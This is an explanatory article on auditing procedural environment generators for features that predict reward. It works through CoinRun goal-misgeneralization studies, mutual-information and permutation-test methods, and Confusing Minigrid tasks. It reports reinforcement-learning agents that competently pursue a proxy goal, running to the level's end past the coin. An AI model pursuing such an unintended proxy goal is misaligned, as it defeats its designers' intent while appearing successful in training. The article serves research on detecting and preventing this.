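# Auditing procedural environment generators for features correlated with reward

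## What is a reward-correlation audit, and why would a level generator need one?

A reward-correlation audit is a statistical check of the environments in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains. The auditor searches those environments, and logs of what the agent did in them, for features that predict reward but that the designer did not mean to reward. An agent can learn to pursue such a feature, and its training scores will look good as long as the feature and the reward keep appearing together.

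Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, which in many games is zero at almost every step. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode is one attempt, from the start to success, failure or the time limit, and its total reward is the return (many algorithms discount later rewards, counting them slightly less). The reward is meant to reflect the intended goal, which is what the designer wants done. In the experiments below, the agent gets no description of that goal, only observations and rewards.

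An agent that trains on a single game level may memorise a sequence of moves. Designers guard against this with a procedural generator, a program that uses random numbers to build a new level each time it runs. Each level is one instance of the environment, such as a maze with its walls and objects. A number called the seed fixes the generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level.

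### CoinRun

OpenAI released CoinRun, a simple platform game, in December 2018 to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen before. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) describes the game. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin is at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

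To build a level, the generator draws a difficulty from 1 to 3. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles occur. There are 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds.

This variety helped agents play levels they had not seen, as its designers intended. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. With 100 training levels, the better of their two main network designs scored 99.4 on the levels it had trained on and 66.6 on new ones. With 16,000, it scored 98.0 and 97.8. Agents with no cap on the number of training levels did best on new ones, at 98.3. According to OpenAI's announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, such an agent sees roughly two million levels, each once.

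The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and the coin was at the far right in every one. A score of 98 therefore showed that the agent could cross unfamiliar terrain to the right-hand end, but not whether it was heading for the coin.

### What happened when researchers moved the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with the coin in its usual place against the right-hand wall. They then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

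Langosco and colleagues tried to describe the agent's goal more precisely than "the end of the level". In one test they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall". The critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimate was highest when the character stood at the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it.

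Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This rate needs to be compared with that of a player with no interest in coins, who would still run into many of them while crossing the corridor-like levels from left to right. Armstrong and colleagues estimated that rate with a baseline that ignores the screen and cycles at random through three moves: right, jump right, and down-right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

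The remaining gap of 3.63 percentage points is probably real, since the sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points, but it is poor evidence of coin-seeking. The baseline runs into monsters and lava and gets stuck, while the trained agent has learned to avoid all of these, and a player that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues give this explanation and support it with a level in which they saw the agent jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

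A fairer comparison keeps the agent's competence the same and removes only the coin's image. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) had already done this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, in a replication that used a different training algorithm. Averaged over ten training runs, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. This matters because Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, had a proprietary remedy to promote in the 2023 paper, and Shah and colleagues had no stake in that remedy.

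The agent may still be weakly sensitive to the coin after training. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than they calculated for a player that could not see it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found little sign of this sensitivity inside the network. They trained a second program to decide when the CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. Given the raw screen, this program called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. Given only the agent's internal summary of the screen, it called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues suggest that the summary does not contain the coin. This inference is indirect, since the second program may have failed to use information that was there,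 but it is consistent with the agent's behaviour.

### Why more levels did not help

Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, and Shah and colleagues set aside almost 100 million for training. Both got agents that went past the coin because of what the generator varies.

The length of a level, *L*, and the horizontal position of the coin, *x*, both vary because the number and length of the sections change from level to level. Their difference, *L* − *x*, hardly changes, because the coin always sits at the end. Suppose a second reward were given for reaching the end of the level instead of for taking the coin. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the two rewards are equal on the training levels, so the training algorithm would receive the same numbers under either rule. Adding another thousand levels with new walls and new monsters would only add another thousand cases in which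 the two rewards agree.

The CoinRun generator varies walls and enemies, which teaches an agent to jump and dodge, but it always places the coin at the end of the level. Varying the coin's position relative to the end would teach the agent which of the two to pursue. Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed", and they found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of training levels made a large difference.

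They also argue that this failure requires the first kind of variety. An agent that had memorised ten levels would fall into a pit on the eleventh, and the cause would clearly be a lack of skill, not a wrong goal. Only a fairly good generator produces an agent skilled enough to reach the wrong goal. Testing on fresh seeds does not help, since the same program builds the test levels. Someone has to examine the generator's output itself.

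### Confounds, proxy goals and goal misgeneralization

In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level is a confound, which is a feature that predicts reward in training although the designer does not mean to reward it. The matching proxy goal is "get to the end". A proxy goal earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but can stop doing so later. Langosco and colleagues observed goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal.

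The word "pursue" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues say an agent has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. Their definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it.

Reward misspecification differs from goal misgeneralization, though a system can have both faults. In misspecification, the designer has written the wrong reward and the agent does well by it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses CoinRun to show the contrast. The agent receives reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the reward is correct, but the agent still learns the wrong goal. If the designer had instead rewarded distance covered to the right, an agent running past the coin would look the same on screen, but the fault would be in the reward. We can distinguish the two cases by scoring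 the agent's behaviour in the new setting with the reward as written. The score is high under misspecification and low under goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which is incorrect under misspecification but only underspecified under misgeneralization, where several goals fit it equally well.

Capability failure, or plain incompetence, is a separate problem. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned in training to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly.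 It ended with a score well below the near-zero score that an agent acting at random would usually get. A competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, which is one reason to distinguish the two failures.

The remedies also differ. A designer fixes a misspecified reward by rewriting it, and may fix incompetence with more training or a better network. Neither step solves the CoinRun problem, where the reward is right and the agent is skilled. The designer has to change the set of levels, or the agent's bias towards one of the goals that fit them. An audit helps with changing the levels. It takes the written reward as given, so it will not detect that the designer has rewarded the wrong thing.

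### The two questions of an audit

An auditor first asks which features predict reward in training. In CoinRun, these include reaching the end of the level, staying alive, and clearing the first pit. Most features that predict reward are harmless because they are steps toward the intended goal.

Hence the second question: do the training data separate that feature from the intended goal? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give it a precise form. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ when the intended goal $R$ sets the reward, and let $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the same quantity for a proxy goal $\tilde R$. The level is non-distinguishing if

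$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In a non-distinguishing level, every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one, so training on it creates no pressure to move the agent away from the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one best way of pursuing the proxy earns less than the maximum reward for the intended goal. For the proxy "get to the end", the published CoinRun levels are in effect all non-distinguishing, but a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along, where a runner can miss it, is distinguishing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a more general form of this situation, "goal-environment ambiguity", in which no behaviour in training can tell two goals apart but behaviour elsewhere can. It shows that training in an ambiguous environment may produce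 an agent that misgeneralizes.

Part of this checking takes little compute because it needs no trained agent, only a random one and a log of positions. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle tracks the ball, so its height closely matches the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between the two heights over 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every tenth frame. An agent that easily beat the opponent in the normal game could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. This correlation bears on the second question more than the first, since it compares two features with each other and leaves out reward. An audit of CoinRun-like data has to calculate both kinds of correlation.

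Even complete answers to both questions don't determine which goal an agent will learn when the data fit several. Langosco and colleagues state that a diverse environment and an available proxy are necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) supports this. Brown and Young trained agents in generated mazes to reach one object of fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The training mazes contained no other object, so shape and colour predicted reward equally well, and an audit of those mazes would have given both features the same score. In the tests, however, shape tended to guide the agents' choices more strongly than colour.

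## How is such an audit carried out?

An auditor lists features of the levels, has an agent play them, records the features alongside the reward, and calculates which features predict the reward. A limited literature search found no published work that does all of this for a generator of reinforcement-learning levels, so the procedure described here combines practices developed separately in medical imaging, game research and statistics.

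The closest examples of such an audit come from medical imaging. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) screened a collection of medical images for attributes that a diagnostic program could use as a shortcut, such as the clinic an image came from. It scored each attribute on utility, which is how much information the attribute carries about the diagnosis, and on detectability, which is how well a neural network can read it off the image. The top suspects are attributes that score high on both but have no medical bearing on the diagnosis. Among 7,387 images of skin lesions from two sites, the top suspect was the source of the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text and to tables of patient data.

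To apply this to CoinRun, we can replace the image with the game screen, the diagnosis with the reward, and the attribute with a feature of the level or of the play. The main difference is that medical images exist before anyone trains on them, whereas a game log depends on who plays, so an auditor of levels has more choices to make.

Developers of reinforcement-learning systems audit their training logs for other faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a round of checks every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments. The checks are for malformed results, infrastructure failures, attempts to read the grader's files, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. None of them measures how strongly a feature of the environment predicts reward.

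### Listing the features

An audit can only score features that someone has thought to record. For CoinRun, a first list might include the length of the level, the number of pits and monsters, the distance from the coin to the end of the level, and events such as jumping or reaching the end.

Game researchers use expressive range analysis to describe a generator's output in this way. Smith and Whitehead (2010) introduced it in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, using Launchpad, their generator for two-dimensional platform games. They chose two measures applicable to any finished level, generated 10,000 levels, and plotted how many had each combination of scores. Then they changed the generator's settings and looked at how the plot changed.

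One measure was linearity, the average distance of the platforms from a straight line fitted through them. The other was leniency, a count of the ways a player can come to harm in a level. Smith and Whitehead advise choosing properties that emerge from the generation process over settings the designer entered, because only emergent properties can show how changing the settings affects the levels.

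Smith and Whitehead's plot showed that Launchpad strongly favoured levels close to a straight line, a bias they had not intended. They attributed it to a small change late in development, which slightly raised the chance that the generator would repeat a component it had just used. Although they had written the program themselves, they report that they would not have noticed the effect without the analysis. This is a good argument for measuring the levels as well as reading the code.

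Expressive range analysis is still commonly used. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) describes it as a fundamental method for evaluating generators, along with corner plots, which show many pairs of measures side by side. However, the original form of expressive range analysis doesn't involve an agent or a reward.

Withington and Tokarchuk (2023) came closer to an audit in *The Right Variety*. They calculated 18 measures for each of 9,015 Super Mario levels, nearly all from nine generators. Half the measures, such as the number of enemies, described the layout, and the rest, such as the number of jumps, described how a search-based program played the level. They also recorded how far through the level the program got, and correlated the 18 measures with one another. The extraction took about 12 hours on a laptop.

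Withington and Tokarchuk wanted to find good axes for expressive range plots. They used the program's progress to check whether playable levels were spread evenly over each plot, but did not rank the measures by how well they predict progress. They had already collected the data for that ranking, which would have been the first result of a reward-correlation audit using progress in place of return.

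Researchers use the same name for different calculations. For example, some compute leniency from jumps, moving platforms and enemies, while others compare the number of enemies with the number of rewards. An auditor should therefore record each feature's formula as well as its name.

### Why a seed is not enough

A generator sets many of a level's features as numerical parameters while building it. Reading these parameters directly is easier and more exact than measuring the features from the finished level. However, many generators take a seed from the user and return only the level, without the parameter values drawn to build it.

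The seed is no substitute for the level's individual features. Suppose an agent plays 10,000 levels once each. Each seed then appears in the log with exactly one return, so by a naive calculation the seed contains all possible information about the return. This result is useless because seed numbers have no meaningful order, so a high return on seed 512 gives no reason to expect one on seed 513. The seed also determines the walls, the monsters and the coin all at once, and the auditor needs to consider them separately.

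Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same problem for researchers who test agents on new levels. They reviewed 55 environments, of which 21 used procedural generation. They point out that when the seed is the only control, a researcher can decide how many levels to train on and little else. To study one factor of variation, the researcher must either label the generated levels or open up the generator to expose its parameters. In what they call controllable environments, the user can set such factors directly. They recommend combining the two approaches, so that the researcher controls the factors of interest and the generator randomises the other details.

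Kirk and colleagues also note that letting users set a parameter often takes more work than revealing its value. Revealing the values is enough for the calculations in an audit. Setting them becomes useful once the auditor has found two features that always occur together and wants levels where they occur separately.

Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 generated games, includes a version of CoinRun and identifies its levels by seed. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, describe Procgen's level generation as a black box. They rewrote the source code to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games, including the number of sections in a level, the size of the map, the agent's speed and the size of the rewards. When the game draws these values at random, one function call returns those used in the current episode. Another call sets new values. In their timings, a step of the game takes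 about 10% longer than in the original. Reading the parameters takes about a fifth as long as one original step, and an auditor needs to do it only once per episode, so logging them adds almost no time.

Exposed parameters are an incomplete list of features, because a choice that a programmer wrote into the code as a fixed rule may have no parameter. One example is the rule that puts the coin at the end of a CoinRun level. The auditor has to think of such features first, then measure them in the finished levels.

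### Levels, episodes or time steps

Next the auditor decides what each row of the data table represents. A row for a level holds the level's parameters and the average return over several attempts. Withington and Tokarchuk arranged their data this way, averaging five runs per level because their program did not always play a level the same way. A row for an episode can also record events, such as whether the character reached the end. A row for a time step records what was true at that moment and whether the agent received a reward.

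The choice affects which confounds can appear in the results. A table of level parameters has no column for reaching the end of a CoinRun level, because that happens during play. The table can include the distance from the coin to the end of the level, but that distance is practically the same in every level.

A table of time steps has the most rows, but it contains less evidence than its size suggests because forty consecutive steps of one episode show nearly the same scene. Tan and colleagues point out that settings with longer episodes contribute more samples. An agent stuck on one level until the limit of 1,000 steps fills as many rows as one that finishes 25 levels in 40 steps each, so that level's peculiarities will weigh heavily in the totals.

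Delayed rewards cause another difficulty. Suppose a character needs a key to open a door and earns a reward only when the door opens. Comparing each step with its immediate reward would miss the key's importance. The auditor can instead compare each step with the reward collected over the rest of the episode, or compare whole episodes.

### Who plays the levels

A level has no return until something plays it, and what can be learned from the log depends on the player. A player that acts at random may collect so few coins that there is hardly any reward to analyse. A player that succeeds in 99% of episodes leaves little variation in the outcome for any feature to explain. The uncertainty about its success is only 0.08 bits per episode (a unit defined below), compared with 1 bit for a player that succeeds half the time. Copies of the agent saved at several stages of training would give a more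 useful mixture of outcomes.

The log also covers only what the player is able to do. The program that Withington and Tokarchuk used cannot backtrack, so its runs don't show what a player would find by turning back. Some correlations come from the player's habits rather than the levels, so the auditor should record which policy produced each episode and repeat the analysis with a different policy.

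### Three measures of dependence

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation. For $n$ pairs of values $(x_i, y_i)$ with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. If either variable never changes, the denominator in the formula is zero and the correlation is undefined.

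Two variables can be related even when their correlation is 0. Suppose that levels come in difficulties 1, 2 and 3, equally often, and that an agent always succeeds on difficulty 2 and always fails on the others. Difficulty then completely determines success, yet *r* is 0 because success rises and then falls by the same amount. Withington and Tokarchuk used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values. It can capture a curved relationship that keeps rising, but it is also 0 in this example.

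Mutual information does not depend on the shape of the relationship. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A variable $Y$ that takes each value $y$ with probability $p(y)$ has entropy

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $X$:

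$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Mutual information is 0 exactly when the two variables are independent, and it never exceeds the entropy of either one. In the invented example above, it is 0.918 bits, the full entropy of success.

For the second question of an audit, whether the data separate a feature from the intended goal, the auditor needs conditional mutual information. This is the information that $X$ still adds about $Y$ when a third variable $Z$ is already known:

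$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}.$$

An experiment by Pavlak and colleagues shows why the condition matters. They invented an artefact that was not in their images and assigned labels for it at random, with a higher probability for malignant lesions. Networks trained to find the artefact scored well above chance because they could predict the label from features of malignancy. Once Pavlak and colleagues conditioned on the diagnosis, the 95% confidence intervals for the remaining information all included zero.

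Drenkow and colleagues used conditional mutual information to score detectability, and an audit of levels could do the same. An agent cannot act on a feature it cannot perceive, however well that feature predicts reward, and a feature it can perceive may be useless as a predictor. In a set of 25,331 skin-lesion images, they scored the year of collection at 0.052 for utility and 0.862 for detectability. Skin colour scored 0.424 for detectability but 0.000 for utility, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis in that dataset. An auditor of CoinRun could train a network to predict each listed feature from the screen and set aside any it fails to predict, provided that the network sees as many past frames as the agent does.

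### A worked example

Suppose an auditor logs 10,000 time steps of a game like CoinRun, covering 250 episodes. The character touches the coin at the end of 200 episodes and dies at the end of the other 50. Each touch earns a reward, so 200 steps carry a reward and 9,800 do not.

At every step, the auditor records whether the character has just arrived at the end of the level ($E$), whether it touches the coin ($C$), and whether it receives a reward ($R$). The stock generator always places the coin at the end, and the character always touches it on arrival. All three variables are therefore "yes" on the same 200 steps and "no" on the rest.

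The probability of a reward on a given step is 200/10,000 = 0.02, and the entropy of the reward is

$$H(R)=-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98=0.1129+0.0286=0.1414\text{ bits}.$$

Knowing whether the character is at the end removes all of this uncertainty, and so does knowing whether it touches the coin:

$$I(E;R)=I(C;R)=0.1414-0=0.141\text{ bits}.$$

Each feature's mutual information with the reward, 0.141 bits, looks small because rewards are so rare that guessing "no reward" is right 98% of the time. The auditor should compare it with the maximum, which is also 0.141 bits. Both features therefore predict the reward perfectly, and a ranking by mutual information would tie them for first place without showing that the designer intended only one of them.

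The conditional measure shows how serious the tie is. Once $E$ is known, no uncertainty about the reward is left for the coin to remove, so

$$I(C;R\mid E)=0-0=0\text{ bits}.$$

Likewise, $I(E;R\mid C)$ is 0. At no point in these 10,000 steps would a player heading for the coin earn a reward and a player heading for the end not earn one, or the reverse. An auditor who sees two zeros beside two high scores should conclude that the features cannot be separated using this log.

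The numbers depend on whether the audit counts steps or whole episodes. For whole episodes, success has a probability of 200/250 = 0.8 and an entropy of 0.722 bits, and "reached the end" carries all 0.722 bits. This is five times the figure in the table of steps, but the confound is no stronger, because it is total in both cases.

The coin, by contrast, is the same distance from the end in every level, so the entropy of that distance is 0 and it carries 0 bits about the episode's return. An auditor who looked only at level parameters would rank the coin's position last, although the problem arose because that position never varied.

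Suppose the designer changes the generator so that it occasionally places the coin somewhere other than the end. A new log has the same totals, but 4 of the 200 coin touches happen away from the end, and there is no coin at 4 of the 200 arrivals at the end.

| | Reward | No reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the end | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Elsewhere | 4 | 9,796 | 9,800 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

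For two yes-or-no variables, the Pearson correlation reduces to a calculation with these counts:

$$r=\frac{196\times 9{,}796-4\times 4}{\sqrt{200\times 9{,}800\times 200\times 9{,}800}}=0.98.$$

To find the mutual information, the auditor needs the uncertainty that remains in each row of the table. Let $h(p)$ be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$. At the end of the level, 4 of 200 arrivals go without a reward, and $h(0.02)$ is 0.1414 bits. Elsewhere, 4 of 9,800 steps carry a reward, and $h(4/9{,}800)$ is 0.0052 bits. Weighting each row by its share of the steps gives

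$$H(R\mid E)=0.02\times 0.1414+0.98\times 0.0052=0.0079\text{ bits},$$

$$I(E;R)=0.1414-0.0079=0.1335\text{ bits}.$$

The end of the level still carries 0.134 of the 0.141 bits, or 94%. Touching the coin determines the reward exactly, so it removes whatever uncertainty the end has left:

$$I(C;R\mid E)=0.0079-0=0.008\text{ bits}.$$

In the other direction, $I(E;R\mid C)$ is still 0, because once we know whether the character touched the coin, knowing whether it reached the end doesn't help us predict the reward.

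The conditional figures now distinguish the coin from the end, because some rewards occur at the coin but not at the end, and none occur at the end without the coin. This asymmetry is evidence about which of the two the reward follows. An auditor who watched only the correlation could miss it, since the correlation falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. The asymmetry rests on 8 steps out of 10,000, and these figures cannot show whether that is enough to redirect an agent.

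Both logs also cover only training. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization requires the proxy and the intended goal to lead to different behavior in the new setting. Judging whether they will requires knowing or guessing where the agent will be used.

### Separating dependence from chance

In real logs, unrelated features rarely score exactly 0. Mutual information calculated directly from counts is never negative, so random fluctuations push the estimate upwards on average. For a feature with *a* possible values, an outcome with *b*, and *N* independent rows, a standard approximation to this bias is

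$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits}.$$

With two yes-or-no variables and 10,000 independent rows, the bias is about 0.00007 bits, which is negligible. With a feature divided into 20 bins and only 250 episodes, it is about 0.055 bits, which could easily make an irrelevant feature look informative. The bias is largest for features with many values, and the seed is the extreme case because it has a new value in every row.

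A permutation test estimates how much mutual information would appear by chance. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among the rows, which breaks any link with the feature but keeps both sets of values, then recalculates the mutual information. The auditor does this 999 times. If *k* of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real score, the *p*-value is (*k* + 1)/1,000. The shuffled scores have the same upward bias as the real one, so the comparison accounts for it. When the auditor tests the seed this way, every shuffled score equals the real one, so the *p*-value is 1 and the test gives no evidence of dependence.

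Neighbouring time steps in an episode are similar, so shuffling them individually, as if they were independent, makes the real score look more unusual than it is. It is safer to shuffle outcomes between whole episodes, or between levels if the agent played each level several times.

A permutation test can also check the conditional result in the worked example. The auditor shuffles rewards only among rows with the same value of $E$. At the end of the level there are 200 arrivals, at most one per episode, and the same 4 lack both a coin and a reward. There are 64,684,950 ways to choose 4 arrivals out of 200, so a random shuffle would assign the 4 missing rewards to the 4 arrivals without a coin about once in 65 million attempts. The 0.008 bits, though small, are therefore not an accident of sampling.

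A dependence can be small but statistically significant, as Pavlak and colleagues also found when they added faint random noise to images and tested whether a network could detect it. At one very low noise level, the adjusted conditional mutual information was only about 0.05 out of a maximum of 1, yet it was higher than essentially all of the permuted scores. At a tenth of that noise level, it was indistinguishable from zero. An auditor should report both the size of a dependence and the test result, because with enough data almost any real dependence becomes significant.

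Testing more features produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 features unrelated to reward at the usual 5% threshold, about 10 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 here. Each feature then needs at least 3,999 shuffles, because the smallest *p*-value a permutation test can give with *n* shuffles is 1/(*n* + 1).

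*Competency Problems* (2021) applies the Bonferroni correction to language data. It assumes that no single word should predict the correct answer, tests every word in a dataset for a correlation with that answer, and flags the words that pass the stricter threshold. The assumption fails for levels, where harmless steps towards the goal also predict the reward. The correction is also conservative and will miss some weak dependences. When missing a confound would be worse than spending an hour on a false alarm, an auditor may reasonably choose a looser threshold and examine more features by hand.

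### The limits of conditional tests

Shuffling within groups worked in the example because $E$ has only two values. When the known variable is continuous, such as the exact length of a level, few rows share a value, so most groups contain a single row and can't be shuffled.

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can fully overcome this. Suppose a test falsely reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. Then it also reports dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given $Z$, so it does no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. This holds for any sample size. Ordinary tests of independence between two variables don't have this problem, because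 shuffling one variable's values across all the rows always gives a valid comparison.

Sorting a continuous variable into bins only partly controls for it. Suppose longer levels contain more monsters, but only length lowers returns. If the auditor divides the levels into short and long and looks for an effect of monsters within each group, monsters will still appear to matter, because the longest levels in each group tend to have the most monsters and the lowest returns. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer levels in each.

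Shah and Peters conclude that such a test can be valid, but only with some additional knowledge about how the variables are related. Their own method predicts $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors vary together. It is reliable if both predictions are accurate enough, which an analyst can at least examine. It can still miss a dependence in which the errors are related but their covariance is zero.

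They also note that conditional independence becomes testable when the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known. An auditor of medical images doesn't know the exact distribution of clinics given a patient's age, but an auditor of a generator can find in its code how it draws the number of monsters for a level of a given length. The auditor can draw new monster counts from the same rule, keep the recorded lengths and returns, and see how often the redrawn counts predict the returns as well as the real ones did. This requires access to the code or to a controllable version of the generator. It works for generator parameters, but not for events such as reaching the end, which also depend on the player.

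### Conditional mutual information inside the agent

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) used the same quantities for a different purpose in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted agents to cope with misleading correlations in their training environments. Their method changes the agent's representation, the list of numbers into which its network compresses the screen.

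In one set of experiments, the agent controls one of two versions of a simulated body, such as a cart balancing either a long or a short pole, and each version needs a different way of moving. Version A is blue in 95% of training episodes and green in the rest, while version B is green in 95% and blue in the rest. An ordinary agent may represent colour and shape with a single number, and then perform badly when the colours change.

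Dunion and colleagues discourage this with an additional training objective. They minimise the conditional mutual information between each number in the representation and all the others, given that number's previous value and the agent's previous action. To do so, they train a second network to distinguish real representations from ones with values swapped between similar situations, and train the agent's network to make the two indistinguishable. Across their tasks, adding this objective raised the return under changed correlations by 77% on average and lengthened the running time by 67%. A version that minimised unconditional mutual information did worse in the task where they compared the two.

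An auditor of the same environment would calculate from the published probabilities that colour and body version have a correlation of 0.90 and share 0.71 bits of information. The auditor would report this to the designer, who could then change the colours. The method of Dunion and colleagues does not calculate these numbers. Its terms relate parts of the representation to one another and to past actions, and do not include the reward. A designer could use the method successfully without learning that the colours were correlated with anything.

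A cleaner representation also would not solve the CoinRun problem by itself. An agent might store "coin" and "end of the level" as two separate numbers and still have no evidence about which earns the reward. In Dunion and colleagues' experiments, 5% of training episodes broke the link between colour and body, so the agent could learn from the rewards which one mattered.

*DRED* (2024) also measures the mutual information between a level's identity and the agent's internal representation in Procgen games. This indicates how far the agent has learned to recognise individual training levels. The measure had a correlation of 0.60 with the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones, so it is useful for detecting memorisation. However, it could be low for an agent that ran past every coin, because running to the right doesn't require knowing which level it is in.

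## Which confounds does an audit catch, and which of its alarms are false?

An auditor can identify a confound when the feature is on the list, varies in the data, and predicts reward imperfectly. The auditor can then count exceptions, which are cases where the feature occurs without the reward or the reward occurs without the feature. A confound with no exceptions can still score highly, but it ties with the intended goal, as reaching the end did in the first CoinRun log above.

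The number of levels an auditor needs depends on how rare the exceptions are. If each level independently has a probability *ε* of containing one, the probability that *n* levels contain none is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs 29 levels when *ε* is 10%, 149 when it is 2%, and about 30,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. If *ε* is zero, the auditor will never see an exception, but cannot tell from a log alone that *ε* is zero rather than very small, though the generator's code may settle the question. Even 10,000 levels without an exception show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

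### Goals that are usually in the same place

Minigrid is a collection of small grid-based tasks for reinforcement-learning research. In one of them, DistShift, the goal is always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moves. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this task as a case study in goal misgeneralization. The trained agent solved it consistently but had not learned to reach the goal in general. Because the goal's position never varies during training, its entropy is 0, and an audit that looks for features correlated with reward would miss it.

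Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six tasks on Minigrid, which they call Confusing Minigrid. Three of them have a misleading arrangement that holds with 90% probability in training and not in testing:

- In Lava-Position, the agent has to get past a row of lava to a goal cell, which is usually at one particular location.
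- In Go to Door, there are four doors, and the one the agent has to reach is usually in the upper wall.
- In Fetch, the agent has to pick up a key. The key is usually yellow, and the other object in the room usually isn't.

These confounds meet all three conditions if the auditor chooses the right rows for the table. With one row per level, the auditor of Go to Door would compare levels where the goal door is in the upper wall with levels where it is elsewhere. A player who is equally good at reaching every door gets the same return in both, so the mutual information between the door's position and the return is 0.

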